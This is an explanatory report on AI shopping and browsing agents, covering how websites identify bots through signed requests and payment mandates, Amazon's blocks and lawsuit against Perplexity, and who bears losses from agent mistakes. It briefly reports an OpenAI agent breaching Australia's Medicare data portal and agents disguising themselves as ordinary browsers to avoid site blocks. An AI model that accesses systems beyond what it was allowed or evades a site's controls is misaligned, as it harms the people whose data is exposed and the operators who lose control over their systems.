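The weakest signal is the user-agent string, a short text that a browser or other program sends to identify itself. Anyone can easily fake it, as Nottingham (2026) points out in *Use Cases for Authentication of Web Bots*. Even an honest developer may prefer to use a common browser's name. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) gives the example of an agent built on Chromium, the open-source basis of Chrome, that identifies itself as Chromium so that pages display correctly.

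Robots.txt is a public file in which a site's operator asks automated visitors, by name, to stay away from some or all pages. It doesn't identify visitors or stop those that ignore it, and a rule addressed to a named bot doesn't match an agent that calls itself Chrome. In *Web Bot Authentication Use Cases* (Needham and Craig, 2025), two BBC representatives reported that bots made about 23% of requests to the broadcaster's main website despite its robots.txt rules. They said the true scale was hard to assess because identification was so inaccurate.

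Network addresses are harder to fake, because a visitor who gave a false one would not receive the website's reply. A provider can publish the addresses its agents use, and a site can compare each visitor with that list. But many providers rent their servers from cloud companies, and Meunier and Major note that buying dedicated addresses is expensive and takes specialist knowledge. Blocking an address also blocks anyone else who uses it, then or later. Nottingham adds that blocked visitors don't learn why, and that a developer who changes addresses loses any reputation the old ones had earned.

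A website can detect an agent by its behaviour without the agent's cooperation. *Anonymous Bot Authentication* (Rescorla and Barnes, 2026) lists signs that include a high volume of requests, little time between them and an apparent attempt to copy the whole site. These signs fit a crawler better than an agent that opens a dozen pages to buy two tickets. Security companies therefore also use fingerprinting, which combines technical details of the browser and device to recognise software.

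Detectors can also mistake people for agents. Suppose agents make 2% of the visits to a shop's website, and a detector flags 90% of those visits but also 1% of visits by people. In 10,000 visits, it flags 180 by agents and 98 by people, so more than a third of the flagged visits are by people. People who navigate by keyboard or with a screen reader may be at particular risk, because their behaviour also differs from that of most visitors.

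### A signed request, step by step

Web Bot Auth is a protocol for adding a digital signature to an automated visitor's requests so that a site can check who sent them (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining Web Bot Auth*). It applies an existing standard, HTTP Message Signatures, which describes how to sign the messages that browsers and websites exchange. The signer creates the signature with a secret private key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, but can't use that key to create one.

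If the Graz tickets were a job for a remote agent, its first request to the railway would work as follows.

1. The agent's provider creates the two keys. It keeps the private key and publishes the public one at a fixed location on its own domain. The user doesn't need a key.
2. The agent opens the railway's search page. Its software prepares a message *m*, which contains at least the railway's domain name, the web address that leads to the provider's public keys, the times when the signature was created and will expire, an identifier for the key, and the label "web-bot-auth".
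3. The software calculates the signature, *s* = Sign(private key, *m*), and sends it with the request. Two further lines in the request state where to find the public keys and what the signature covers.
4. The railway's server, or a company that filters its traffic, fetches the public keys from the provider's domain, unless it already has a recent copy. It selects the one that matches the identifier.
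5. The server rebuilds *m* from the request it received and calculates Verify(public key, *m*, *s*). If anyone has changed a part of the request that the signature covers, the check fails.

The server may also be unable to retrieve the provider's keys. In that case, Meunier and Major advise sites to treat the request as unverified rather than invalid, and to use their usual methods of detecting bots.

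### What a valid signature proves

A valid signature proves that someone with a key from the provider's published list signed those details. The railway can therefore recognise the provider on later visits, even if the provider has changed its servers or replaced its key. The signature doesn't prove that the provider is honest, that the agent is harmless or that anyone authorised the request. A fraudster can register a domain, publish a key there and sign every request correctly.

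The signature also doesn't identify the user. Meunier and Major advise against giving each person their own key, because sites could use it to track them. The protocol doesn't establish who authorised whom, either. If one company's agent works through another company's remote browser, both can sign the request, but the signatures don't prove that the agent's provider permitted the browser to act for it.

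A signature that covers only the required details specifies the railway's domain, but not the page or the contents of a form, so someone who copied it could attach it to a different request to the railway until it expired. Meunier and Major recommend a lifetime of no more than 24 hours. For a purchase, the provider should also sign the page's address and a digest of the form, a short code that changes if the form's contents change. Patton (2025), a Cloudflare engineer, wrote to the group responsible for HTTP that the signatures might still not be secure enough for this use. Patton and a colleague proposed tying each signature to a single encrypted connection, so that a copy would not work on another connection.

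Someone who stole the private key could sign new requests. The provider can remove the matching public key from its list, but a site will accept the thief's signatures until it refreshes its copy of the list, which can take a day in one example in the draft.

A missing signature doesn't show whether a request came from an agent or a person. Loosemore proposes the rule "No signature, no entry", which could work for a separate service that only agents use. On an ordinary website, the rule would shut out nearly all customers because their browsers don't sign requests.

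### How far signing has spread

Cloudflare proposed Web Bot Auth in May 2025, according to Rijo (2026), in *Meta's Muse agent gains a signed ID in a quiet test*. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards, approved a working group that October and adopted the protocol as a working draft on 1 September 2026. The draft, by Meunier of Cloudflare and Major of Google, can still change, and it expires in March 2027 unless they update it.

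Meta began signing some of Muse's requests around 12 October 2026, without announcing it. The bot-detection company DataDome noticed the signatures, but reported at the end of the month that relatively few requests carried them, so the company still needed fingerprinting. Meta's public documentation for its crawlers described only how to check network addresses.

A few providers could quickly change how agents identify themselves to websites. Southern (2026) reports in *Meta's Muse Now Sends Most AI Agent Requests One Security Firm Sees* that two companies' agents made most of the agent requests one security firm observed in one month. Most requests went to product and search pages, not checkouts. The firm could count only the agents it recognised, so agents in users' own browsers are probably underrepresented.

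### From mandate to charge

Even a perfect signature on a request doesn't show that the user agreed to pay 82 euros for two train tickets. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, addresses this with mandates, which are signed records of what the user authorised. In the version Google announced in September 2025, a purchase with the user present would go roughly like this:

1. The agent chooses the 16:58 train and two adjacent seats. The railway signs the resulting cart, which commits it to those tickets at 82 euros.
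2. The user sees the cart on a trusted screen, such as their phone's, and approves it. The phone signs the approval with a key stored on the device. This creates the *cart mandate*.
3. A separate *payment mandate* tells the card network and the user's bank that an AI agent took part and that the user was present.
4. The railway's payment company obtains the card details from the service that stores them for the user, so the agent doesn't have to handle the card number. The bank can ask the user for a further check.
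5. The bank approves the charge, and the railway issues the tickets. If the railway charged 93.80 euros, the user could point to the signed cart as evidence.

If the user expects to be asleep when the tickets go on sale, they can sign an *intent mandate* beforehand, which might allow the agent to buy two tickets for Friday after four o'clock for at most 90 euros. This limits the loss but doesn't guarantee a good purchase. If the railway's pre-ticked insurance added 7 euros and brought the total to 89, an agent that overlooked the box would still be within the limit.

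Visa announced its Trusted Agent Protocol in October 2025. It uses the same kind of signed requests as Web Bot Auth, but a merchant can check them against Visa's list of keys for agents it has approved. The signature indicates whether the agent is browsing or paying, and the agent can pass on information that helps the merchant recognise a returning customer.

| Protocol | Who signs | What the merchant learns |
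|---|---|---|
| Web Bot Auth | The agent's provider | Which domain's key signed the request |
| Trusted Agent Protocol | The approved agent | That Visa has approved the agent, and whether it is browsing or paying |
| AP2 | The user and the merchant | What the user authorised, and at what price |

The protocols can work together, since knowing who runs an agent is separate from knowing what its user authorised. But a shop doesn't need any of them to sell to an agent. ChatGPT Wallet, for example, pays through shops' existing systems.

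### Amazon closes its doors and others open them

In the summer of 2025 Amazon added rules to its robots.txt file against bots from Anthropic, Perplexity and Google's Project Mariner. It extended the rules in August to bots from Meta, Huawei, Mistral and others, according to Modern Retail's *Amazon quietly blocks AI bots from Meta, Google, Huawei and more* (2025). In November it added ChatGPT-User, the name ChatGPT uses when it fetches a page to answer a user's question. These rules were requests, and they covered both crawlers that collect training data and software that acts for shoppers.

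Amazon has a commercial reason to keep agents out. Modern Retail's *Amazon quietly blocks more of OpenAI’s ChatGPT web crawlers* (2025) puts Amazon's advertising revenue at roughly $56 billion a year, which depends on people looking at its pages. Amazon also sells through its own AI tools. Its chief executive, Andy Jassy, gave another reason when he said that many shopping agents got prices, delivery times and stock wrong, but he expected Amazon to find ways to work with them.

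In September 2026 Amazon blocked Muse after Meta refused its request to keep the agent off Amazon's site, according to Kitson (2026) in *Amazon blocks shoppers who use Meta’s latest AI agent*. People who tried to shop with Muse saw a message saying that an "unauthorised AI agent" was violating Amazon's terms of use. Bishop (2026) reports in *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping* that Amazon cited security, privacy and transparency. Amazon also planned to block Google's and OpenAI's agents, according to TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026).

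The complaint about transparency had some basis, because Muse did not identify itself to websites at the time. Amazon made a similar complaint about Comet in the lawsuit described in Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Sues to Stop Perplexity From Using AI Tool to Buy Stuff* (2025). But the block also gives providers a reason not to sign their agents' requests. A signature would let Amazon recognise Muse with certainty, while an agent that passes for a customer's browser might avoid the block.

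Other shops have been more welcoming. Walmart and eBay had added no rules against AI bots when Modern Retail checked in August 2025, and by November Walmart, Etsy and Target had made agreements with OpenAI. Shopify's 2025 policy required a human review step for agents that buy things and directed developers to its own checkout technology. Shopify now lets agents place orders through WebMCP once the buyer has given permission.

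Cloudflare's customers can also allow an agent on only part of a site. *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues* (Rijo, 2026) describes a control that blocks some agents only on pages with advertising. A newspaper could use it to let an agent manage a reader's subscription but not read the articles.

### Fair limits or gatekeeping

Identification helps sites that receive a lot of automated traffic. Rescorla and Barnes cite estimates that bots account for about 35% of traffic at Wikimedia, which runs Wikipedia, and over half of the traffic that Cloudflare sees. A site operator who can tell providers apart can slow down the one overloading the site, leave the others alone and send a complaint to the right company. Nottingham found little controversy about limiting excessive traffic or holding bots accountable for what they do.

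A site can limit excessive traffic without knowing who sent it. Nottingham notes that a site can treat abuse as behaviour, whoever is responsible. Setting a limit for each provider can also be unfair when many people share an agent. If a shop allows a provider 1,000 requests a minute and one user's price checks take up 900, the provider's other users have to share the remaining 100.

Cloudflare's Hashed User ID is a code that stands for one account behind a shared agent. A shop can use it to block an abusive user without blocking everyone who uses the same agent. But a code that stays the same from visit to visit also lets the shop link those visits, even if the user never signs in. If different shops received the same code, they could combine their records. Giving each shop a different code and changing it regularly would reduce the tracking but make repeat offenders harder to recognise.

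When agents identify themselves by name, sites can also exclude competitors more easily. Amazon could refuse Muse and admit an agent that pays it a commission, and users would lose a tool for comparing Amazon's prices with other shops'. A site could also show agents different information without saying so. Nottingham reports anecdotal evidence that sites more often withhold information from bots than give them extra, and says some sites prefer to hide prices. A shopper would have no obvious way of knowing that their agent had received an incomplete list.

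Whoever keeps the list of approved agents may also gain the power to exclude agents. A new developer can produce valid signatures immediately, but they are of little use if shops admit only domains they already know. Most small shops won't investigate every new agent themselves, so they will probably rely on a list from a security company or a payment network. Cloudflare is in a strong position because it proposed Web Bot Auth, reviews which bots count as verified and sells sites the tools to block the rest. It has also announced a coalition to bring further standards for agents to the IETF, but has not named the members.

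Some of this power predates signatures. Sites already keep lists of network addresses, which favour companies that can afford their own addresses, whereas a signature lets a small developer change servers without losing its reputation. Nottingham also observes that some bots have disproportionate power over the sites they visit. A guesthouse, for example, has little influence over Meta. The greatest risk to competition comes from requiring agents to be on one company's list to enter most of the web.

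One remedy is to make the lists open. *Registry and Signature Agent card* (2026) proposes a standard file in which developers state each agent's identity, purpose, expected request rate and keys. Anyone could compile a list from such files, and a site could switch to another list without asking agents to register again. Someone would still have to check the statements, since they come from the developers.

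Rescorla and Barnes propose a way to limit agents' visits to a site without identifying the agents. A developer registers with an organisation they call an anchor, which might check that the developer is a registered company or has paid $100. The agent then uses a zero-knowledge proof, which establishes a fact without revealing anything else, to show a site that it has the anchor's endorsement and hasn't already used it there in the current period. It then gets a credential for a limited number of visits. The site learns which anchor endorsed the agent, but not which agent it is.

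Amazon couldn't use this credential to refuse Muse while admitting a smaller rival from the same anchor, though it might still recognise Muse by its network address. Nor could it use the credential for legitimate controls, such as auditing one agent's behaviour or keeping a list of banned agents. A developer could also get around the limits by registering several times if registration is cheap. The anchors would become gatekeepers. Many anchors would spread that power, but developers might then have to register with each one. The proposal is at an early stage and has not had a thorough security analysis.

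Loosemore suggests putting limits on the action as well as checking the agent. A railway could cap the number of tickets per account, ask the user to confirm an unusual order, send a receipt and allow a short time to cancel. These measures don't require a list of approved agents, and they work even when an agent in the user's own browser is indistinguishable from the user. They don't recover the cost of serving millions of page views, so a site still needs to limit traffic. But because a well-known agent can still buy the wrong ticket, they protect the shop and the customer in an ordinary purchase better than knowing who provides the agent.

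## Whether a site may refuse agents, and who answers for their acts

A website operator can block an agent it recognises, but taking the agent's provider to court is harder. In August 2026 a federal appeals court ruled that Perplexity had probably not broken anti-hacking law by letting its agent shop on Amazon. The court reasoned that the customer, not Perplexity, was visiting the site. Contract law also usually treats an agent's purchases as the customer's, so a customer whose agent buys the wrong thing normally has to pay for it.

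### How Amazon v. Perplexity began

Before Perplexity released its Comet browser, Amazon told the company that its AI products were not authorised to use Amazon's store. Amazon wanted Comet's Assistant, the feature that shops for the user, to identify itself. According to the law firm Ropes & Gray, Perplexity declined to send a user-agent string that would have let Amazon recognise and block the Assistant. Amazon tried technical blocks and a cease-and-desist letter, and in November 2025 it sued in a federal court in California.

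Amazon sued mainly under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the federal law against hacking, and added a claim under California's equivalent. The CFAA prohibits intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation and obtaining information from it. It is a criminal law, but a company can also sue under it after suffering at least $5,000 in damage.

On 9 March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon a preliminary injunction against Perplexity, a temporary order that applies while the case continues. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that she granted it because Amazon had not authorised Perplexity's access, and that it made no difference that Amazon's customers had. The law firm WSGR notes that Chesney considered it a close question.

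The order barred Perplexity from using AI agents in the password-protected parts of Amazon's site and required it to destroy the data it had obtained there, according to eWeek's *Amazon Wins Injunction Against Perplexity Over Comet Browser Access*. The order never took effect. Chesney gave Perplexity a week to seek relief from the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, which put the order on hold the day it was due to start (Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026)).

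### The arguments on appeal

Perplexity argued that an agent shopping on Amazon does nothing different from a person using a browser, according to Law360's *Court Stays Perplexity AI Agent Injunction After 9th Circuit Order* (2026). It said that none of its computers had contacted Amazon's, and that any intention to enter a protected page, such as the checkout, belonged to the user who gave the instruction. Perplexity also accused Amazon of trying to stifle competition to promote its own AI tools and "bombard" users with adverts (Atkins, 2026, *Amazon's Bot Ban Aims To Stifle AI Rivals, 9th Circ. Told*). Amazon does have advertising to protect, but that commercial motive doesn't make its legal claim wrong.

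Amazon called Comet "a textbook violation" of both laws (Konnath, 2026, *Amazon Urges 9th Circ. To Uphold Block On Perplexity AI Bot*). Its main factual reply was that Perplexity's servers were not passive, because they sent the Assistant instructions for acting inside customers' accounts. Amazon also complained that automated buyers "degraded" the shopping experience (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

Amazon has since defended its demand for openness by comparing shopping agents to food delivery apps, which take orders for restaurants, and to online travel agencies, which sell airlines' seats. The comparison fits Amazon's own Buy for Me better than it fits Comet. A delivery app advertises restaurants' dishes to its own customers, and Buy for Me similarly advertised other shops' products, without asking the shops. Comet instead worked inside an account the customer already had with Amazon.

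Several civil liberties groups supported Perplexity, mostly because they worried about how a broad reading of the CFAA could affect other software. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and the Knight First Amendment Institute, which works on free speech, filed a joint brief, *Brief of Amici Curiae American Civil Liberties Union* (2026). Journalists and researchers study online platforms with browser extensions and other automated tools, and often rely on volunteers who give the tools access to their own accounts. The Knight Institute warns that Amazon's reading could make such research illegal. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, also asked the court to reverse the injunction, and Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, joined its *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026).

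At the hearing, Judge Eric Tung said that "much of this case turns on the proper analogy," according to Stockopedia. He suggested that the user might be handing Perplexity a key, which Perplexity then used to enter Amazon's computers. Judge John Hinderaker pointed out that Congress had passed the law in 1986 and asked whether an AI agent ever has intent.

### Why the user is the visitor

The three judges lifted the injunction on 4 August. They started by noting that the browser on the user's computer requests the page from Amazon. The Assistant takes screenshots and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for the browser to carry out. Perplexity's servers never exchange data with Amazon's.

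The court also rejected the argument that Perplexity was using the Assistant to access Amazon's computers remotely. The CFAA applies to "whoever" gains access, which means a person or a company, and the Assistant is "a tool, not a person". The court concluded that the customer was the one using the tool, and that Perplexity did not enter Amazon's computers by receiving screenshots and sending instructions.

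The judges also applied the rule of lenity, under which courts resolve doubts about a criminal law in favour of the accused. If Perplexity was violating the law against hacking, its customers might be committing a crime by helping it, and the court did not think Congress had intended that. It also found that the injunction "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology", as quoted in MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

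The court had to explain why an earlier case had gone the other way. Power Ventures ran a service that combined people's accounts from several social networks. Facebook told it to stop, but it continued with its users' permission. In 2016 the Ninth Circuit held that this violated the CFAA. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) summarises the rule from that case as allowing a platform to withdraw a third party's access even if users have willingly shared their passwords. In *Meta v. BrandTotal* (2022), by contrast, a trial court declined to apply the CFAA to a browser extension that passively collected data the user's computer had already received.

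| Software | What it did | Whose computer contacted the platform | Result under the CFAA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power Ventures | Caused messages to go out on Facebook | Power Ventures', as the court assumed | Violation |
| BrandTotal's extension | Collected data already on the user's computer | The user's | No access by BrandTotal |
| Comet's Assistant | Searched, clicked and bought | The user's | Probably no access by Perplexity |
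| Meta's Muse | Searches, clicks and buys | Meta's | Undecided |

Comet's Assistant resembled Power Ventures in what it did but BrandTotal in how it connected to the website, and the court treated the connection as decisive. Judges can check how an agent connects, but that has little to do with what Amazon objected to. Perplexity's servers determined each click, and Amazon's pages would have received the same clicks if the browser had also run there.

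The ruling is also narrow, because the judges did not decide whose permission counts. ZwillGen's *Web Scraping Digest* (2026) observes that they considered who "accesses" Amazon's computers instead of whether Perplexity had authorisation. A customer's permission therefore still doesn't override a platform's refusal when the provider itself gains access.

### What Amazon did next

On 18 August Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to rehear the case, according to FindLaw. Amazon called Perplexity's tool "uniquely reckless" (Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*). The court refused on 10 September. The lawsuit continues, because the ruling concerned only the temporary order.

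*Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) describes Amazon's amended complaint, filed on 21 September, as relying on contract law instead of hacking law. In it, Amazon accuses Perplexity of telling the Ninth Circuit something inconsistent with what Perplexity's own servers did. Amazon has not yet proved this, but the accusation matters because the August ruling depended heavily on a technical description. If Perplexity's servers turned out to have contacted Amazon's directly, Amazon could bring its original claim again with better facts.

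Amazon began blocking Muse the evening before it filed the complaint. In the message that Muse's users saw, Amazon also relied on a contract, citing the Conditions of Use "to which our customers have agreed".

### What a site can still do

The ruling does not require websites to admit agents. An operator can block them, and the court noted in a footnote that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service. Breaking a site's terms can be expensive. LinkedIn failed to stop the data company hiQ with the CFAA, but a trial court later found that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement. The case ended in 2022 with a permanent injunction and $500,000 in damages, according to Ropes & Gray.

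Amazon's terms are poorly suited to a claim against Perplexity, though. IAPP's *Amazon-Perplexity dispute raises questions over AI agent liability* points out that the provisions on agents address customers who "use, allow, enable, or cause the deployment of an Agent", not the companies that make agents. The customers are therefore most clearly in breach. Amazon could close their accounts or, in theory, sue them, but few retailers want to sue their customers. To use the terms against Perplexity, Amazon might have to show that Perplexity had agreed to them or had wrongfully induced customers to break them.

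The court also left open claims in tort, the law of civil wrongs. One possible claim is trespass to chattels, which means interfering with another person's property, here Amazon's servers. Under the California Supreme Court's 2003 decision in *Intel v. Hamidi*, a computer's owner must show that the interference damaged the computer or impaired its working. A single agent looking for a lamp is unlikely to do either. WSGR adds that Amazon could try a claim under the federal ban on bypassing technical locks on copyrighted works.

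The largest gap concerns agents that run on the provider's servers. Muse works from a computer in Meta's cloud, so Meta's equipment connects to the shop's site. Meta's refusal to keep Muse off Amazon's site looks much like the refusal that led Power Ventures to lose its case. Meta could reply that its customers choose the task and use their own accounts, so they are the visitors wherever the browser runs. The court described the Assistant as a tool, which would support that argument, but it also emphasized the connection to the site, which would weaken it. ChatGPT's cloud browser and OpenAI's dots raise the same issue.

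WSGR advises providers to avoid direct connections between their own computers and the sites their agents visit. Providers who follow that advice will run more agents in users' own browsers, where websites have the most trouble recognising them. The ruling could make it harder for sites to refuse agents in practice as well as in court. It helps providers less with always-on agents, which have to keep working after the user's laptop is shut.

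Commentators disagree about whether the law should do more for Amazon. Jake Karr, a lawyer at the Knight First Amendment Institute, called the decision "a win for user control" in *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity’s AI Agents*. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, welcomed it as better precedent than the trial court's order. Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law and commented alongside McCarthy, was less comfortable. If every site could set legally binding conditions on how people browse, ordinary users would risk lawsuits over terms they never read. But Amazon had stated its wishes plainly, and operators do need the power to exclude hostile visitors, though Goldman expects them to claim more of that power than they need.

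Goldman also warned that a provider could become the legally relevant actor by doing too much for its users, and that nobody yet knows how much is too much. An agent that buys a particular lamp on a user's instructions is close to a tool. That description is harder to apply to an agent that detects that the old lamp has broken, chooses a replacement and orders it overnight.

### Contracts that agents make

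American contract law already covers purchases made by software. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA) of 1999, which every state except New York has adopted, defines an "electronic agent" as a program that someone uses to start an action, or respond to one, without a person reviewing it. Under section 14, two such programs can form a contract even if no person was aware of their actions or saw the terms. So when a web agent clicks "Pay now" and a shop's software accepts the order, the customer and the shop normally have a contract.

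American law generally treats an electronic agent as an instrument of the person who uses it, rather than as an agent in the older legal sense, like an employee or an estate agent. This is because a human agent who exceeds their authority may have to compensate the seller, while software has no money and no legal duties. The rule is harsh on a user whose program does something they never wanted, but a shop would find it hard to sell online if any customer could disown an order by blaming the software.

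The same principle applies to businesses. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia held Air Canada responsible for its chatbot's wrong information about bereavement fares. It rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was a separate legal entity. An airline would have similar difficulty disowning its chatbot's promise of a free hotel room to the Lisbon traveller's agent.

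The European Union has no general rule on contracts made by software, so national law applies. In a 2012 case about an online flight booking, Germany's Federal Court of Justice attributed an automated declaration to the person using the computer system, not to the system. English courts ask what a reasonable person in the seller's position would have understood the buyer to mean. A buyer who was mistaken about a contract's terms can escape it if the seller knew or should have known of the mistake.

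Deciding what a party knew is harder when both sides use software. In *Quoine v. B2C2* (2020), Singapore's highest court considered automated currency trades made at about 250 times the market rate. It looked at what the programmer of the trading software had known and let the trades stand. That software followed fixed rules, but no programmer decides which date a language model will pick, so the test fits language models poorly.

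The United Nations' commission on trade law adopted a model law in 2024 with an optional rule on unexpected automated actions. Under this rule, the other party to a transaction can't rely on an automated action if the user could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew this or should have known. The rule binds nobody until a country enacts it. It would help a customer whose agent ordered 400 toasters, but not one whose agent made a mistake that looked like an ordinary order.

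### A ticket for the wrong date

Suppose a user in Boston tells an agent to book a flight to Chicago on Friday 19 March, two weeks ahead. The agent clicks one row too low in the calendar and selects 26 March. The airline's review page shows the wrong date, but the agent overlooks the error and pays $300 for a non-refundable ticket. The user reads the confirmation email two days later. The table also covers the same mistake with a German or British airline.

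| Rule | When the user can recover the money | Who bears the loss here |
|---|---|---|
| US 24-hour rule for airlines | Cancellation within a day of booking, at least a week before departure | The user, who noticed a day too late |
| UETA, section 10 | The individual made the error and the seller's software gave no chance to correct it | The user |
| Mistake in American and English law | Mainly if the airline knew or should have known of the mistake | The user |
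| Mistake in German law | The user contests the contract promptly after discovering the error | Possibly shared |
| EU and UK withdrawal rights | Within 14 days for many online purchases, but not passenger transport | The user |
| Card dispute | The payment was unauthorised or the airline broke its promise | Probably the user |
| Claim against the agent's provider | The provider broke a duty to the user that its terms don't validly exclude | Uncertain |

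Section 10 of UETA lets people undo certain mistakes in automated transactions, including an error "made by the individual", such as typing 11 instead of 1. The person must report the error promptly and return what they received without having benefited from it. The drafters' comment treats an error by an electronic agent as a system error, which the section normally leaves to the general law of mistake. Even though the user never saw the review page, it would defeat the claim in any case because it offered a chance to correct the date.

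The general law of mistake doesn't help much either. Thousands of people fly to Chicago on 26 March, so the airline had no reason to suspect an error. Disclosing that the customer was using an AI would not change this, because the airline still would not know which date the customer wanted. If the agent had booked two flights for the same passenger at the same time, the airline might have had reason to suspect an error.

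German law is more generous to the person who made the mistake. Someone who says something they didn't mean can contest the contract if they do so without undue delay, but must compensate the other side for losses from relying on it. A court might treat the agent's wrong click as this kind of error. The user would then owe the airline what it lost by holding the seat, which could be little if the airline resold the seat and most of the fare if it didn't.

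Consumers in the EU and the UK usually have a withdrawal right that lets them return goods bought online within 14 days without giving a reason, so an agent that orders the wrong lamp may cost its user only the return postage. Since June 2026, EU law has required traders to provide an online withdrawal function where the right exists. The right doesn't cover passenger transport, or hotel rooms and leisure events for a specific date. These are some of the main things agents book, and they quickly lose their value if nobody uses them.

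European law bars traders from charging transport customers for extras through pre-ticked boxes, and a customer charged this way can claim the payment back. The user in Vienna whose agent overlooked the pre-ticked insurance would therefore have a better claim than the user whose agent chose the wrong date.

EU law requires the order button to make clear that the consumer must pay. If it doesn't, the consumer isn't bound by the order. The rule is designed for a person who reads the button, so it is arguable whether an agent's click shows that its user accepted the obligation.

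### Why the bank may not help

A bank could well decide that the wrong-date purchase was authorised and refuse the refund that people often expect from their card company. For credit cards, American law limits a customer's liability to $50 when a person uses the card without actual, implied or apparent authority. That limit may not apply here, because the agent isn't a person and the user gave it the means to pay. For debit cards and bank transfers, federal rules don't treat a payment as unauthorised if the customer gave the card or login to whoever made it, unless the customer had already told the bank to stop accepting that person's payments.

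Customers can also dispute a charge if the seller doesn't deliver what it promised, but that doesn't help here because the airline is ready to fly the passenger to Chicago on 26 March. In the UK, section 75 of the Consumer Credit Act makes the card company share the seller's liability on many purchases over £100, but for the same reason the airline has no liability to share here.

In the EU, a payment counts as authorised only if the payer has consented to it. A user who approved "300 euros to the airline" in their banking app consented to the payment, even if the ticket was for the wrong date. Consent is less clear when an agent pays without asking and exceeds a limit the user had set. A signed record of that limit, such as an intent mandate under Google's payment protocol, would be useful evidence. In the case of the wrong date, such a record would mainly prove that the agent had made a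 mistake, which doesn't give the user a claim against the airline.

### What the provider owes its user

The provider is the only other party that could have prevented the mistake, but its terms may make a claim hardly worth bringing. In its December 2024 terms of use for customers outside Europe, OpenAI told users to check the accuracy of its services' output and limited its liability to the greater of $100 and what the customer had paid for the service over the previous 12 months. Someone who had paid $20 a month for a year could recover at most $240 of the $300, and only after showing that OpenAI was liable.

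Providers have less freedom to write such terms for consumers in Europe. EU law requires a paid digital service to be fit for its usual purposes and to match its description. If the service falls short, the customer can demand to have it fixed, to pay less or to end the contract. National law determines compensation for a wasted ticket. In the UK, a trader must provide a service with reasonable care and skill and can't exclude that duty in a consumer contract. One wrong click doesn't prove carelessness, since even a careful provider's agent makes mistakes. A user would have a stronger case if the provider knew that its agent often misread calendars and still advertised it for booking flights.

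The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers products sold from 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. It makes manufacturers pay for harm from defects without proof of fault, but only if the harm is an injury, damage to property or the loss of data, so it doesn't cover a fare wasted through an agent's mistake. The European Commission proposed a separate directive to make it easier to sue over harm from AI, but withdrew it in 2025.

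Records of what the user saw could decide a dispute with the provider. If the agent asked, "Shall I pay $300 for the flight on 26 March?" and the user agreed, the provider can argue that the user accepted the date. If the request gave 19 March while the order said 26 March, the user relied on a false statement by the provider's product. If the request mentioned only the price, both sides would have an argument.

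There is a good case for making providers bear more of these losses. A provider can fix a fault in how its agent reads calendars for everyone at once and spread the cost of the remaining errors across all its subscribers, whereas a user can only check each booking. But if providers had to compensate users in full, some users would blame the agent after changing their minds about a trip. Refunding only purchases that contradict a recorded instruction would avoid most of that problem.

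### The Medicare portal

An agent can also harm people who never agreed to deal with it. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government did not learn of it until September. The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable", and the government began planning stricter rules for AI, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026).

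Public criticism centred on OpenAI, but that doesn't establish legal liability. The rules on mistaken purchases offer little guidance, because the portal's operator had not sold anything to the agent or its user. Claims over a breach like this depend mainly on privacy, computer-crime and negligence law. The delay matters under all three, since an operator that doesn't know about a breach can't close the gap, preserve the evidence or warn the people whose data it holds.

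## Permissions, confirmations and takeover

When an agent buys the wrong ticket, the user usually bears the loss, so they need a chance to stop the purchase. Providers offer controls before the task, while it runs and after it ends. They disagree most about payment. ChatGPT can pay once the user approves, while Anthropic does not let Claude in Chrome buy anything.

### Limits set before the task

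A site limit determines which websites the agent may open. By default, ChatGPT's cloud browser asks before it visits a new site. Users can instead let ChatGPT check each address and ask only about those that seem unsafe, or allow every site, which OpenAI advises against. These limits don't prevent mistakes on an approved site, such as overlooking the Vienna railway's pre-ticked insurance.

Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* describes three modes. In Manual mode, the user approves what Claude does. In Auto mode, Claude checks its own actions for safety and asks only when needed. Skip mode removes both the questions and the checks. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely*, the side panel in Cowork, the company's agent for office work, starts in Auto mode, so a user who wants to review every action has to change the setting.

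Providers also set limits that users can't remove. Claude in Chrome is not allowed to create accounts, trade shares or permanently delete files in any mode. In 2025, OpenAI's Operator refused banking transactions, but only when the model recognised them, which it did in 94% of test cases.

Spending limits work best when the payment system enforces them. Link, Stripe's payment service, issues virtual cards to agents and requires the user's biometric approval, such as a fingerprint, for each purchase. If the user disconnects an agent, its cards expire, according to Link. Google's Gemini app lets users set a hard spending cap before a task, according to Newsroom America's *Google's Gemini Can Now Book Appointments, Pay Bills and Order Groceries* (2026).

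A spending cap on the whole task can prevent errors that a cap on each purchase would allow. The agent that accidentally booked two hotel rooms at 120 euros each would have stayed within a cap of 150 euros per purchase, but a cap of 150 euros for the whole task would have stopped the second booking.

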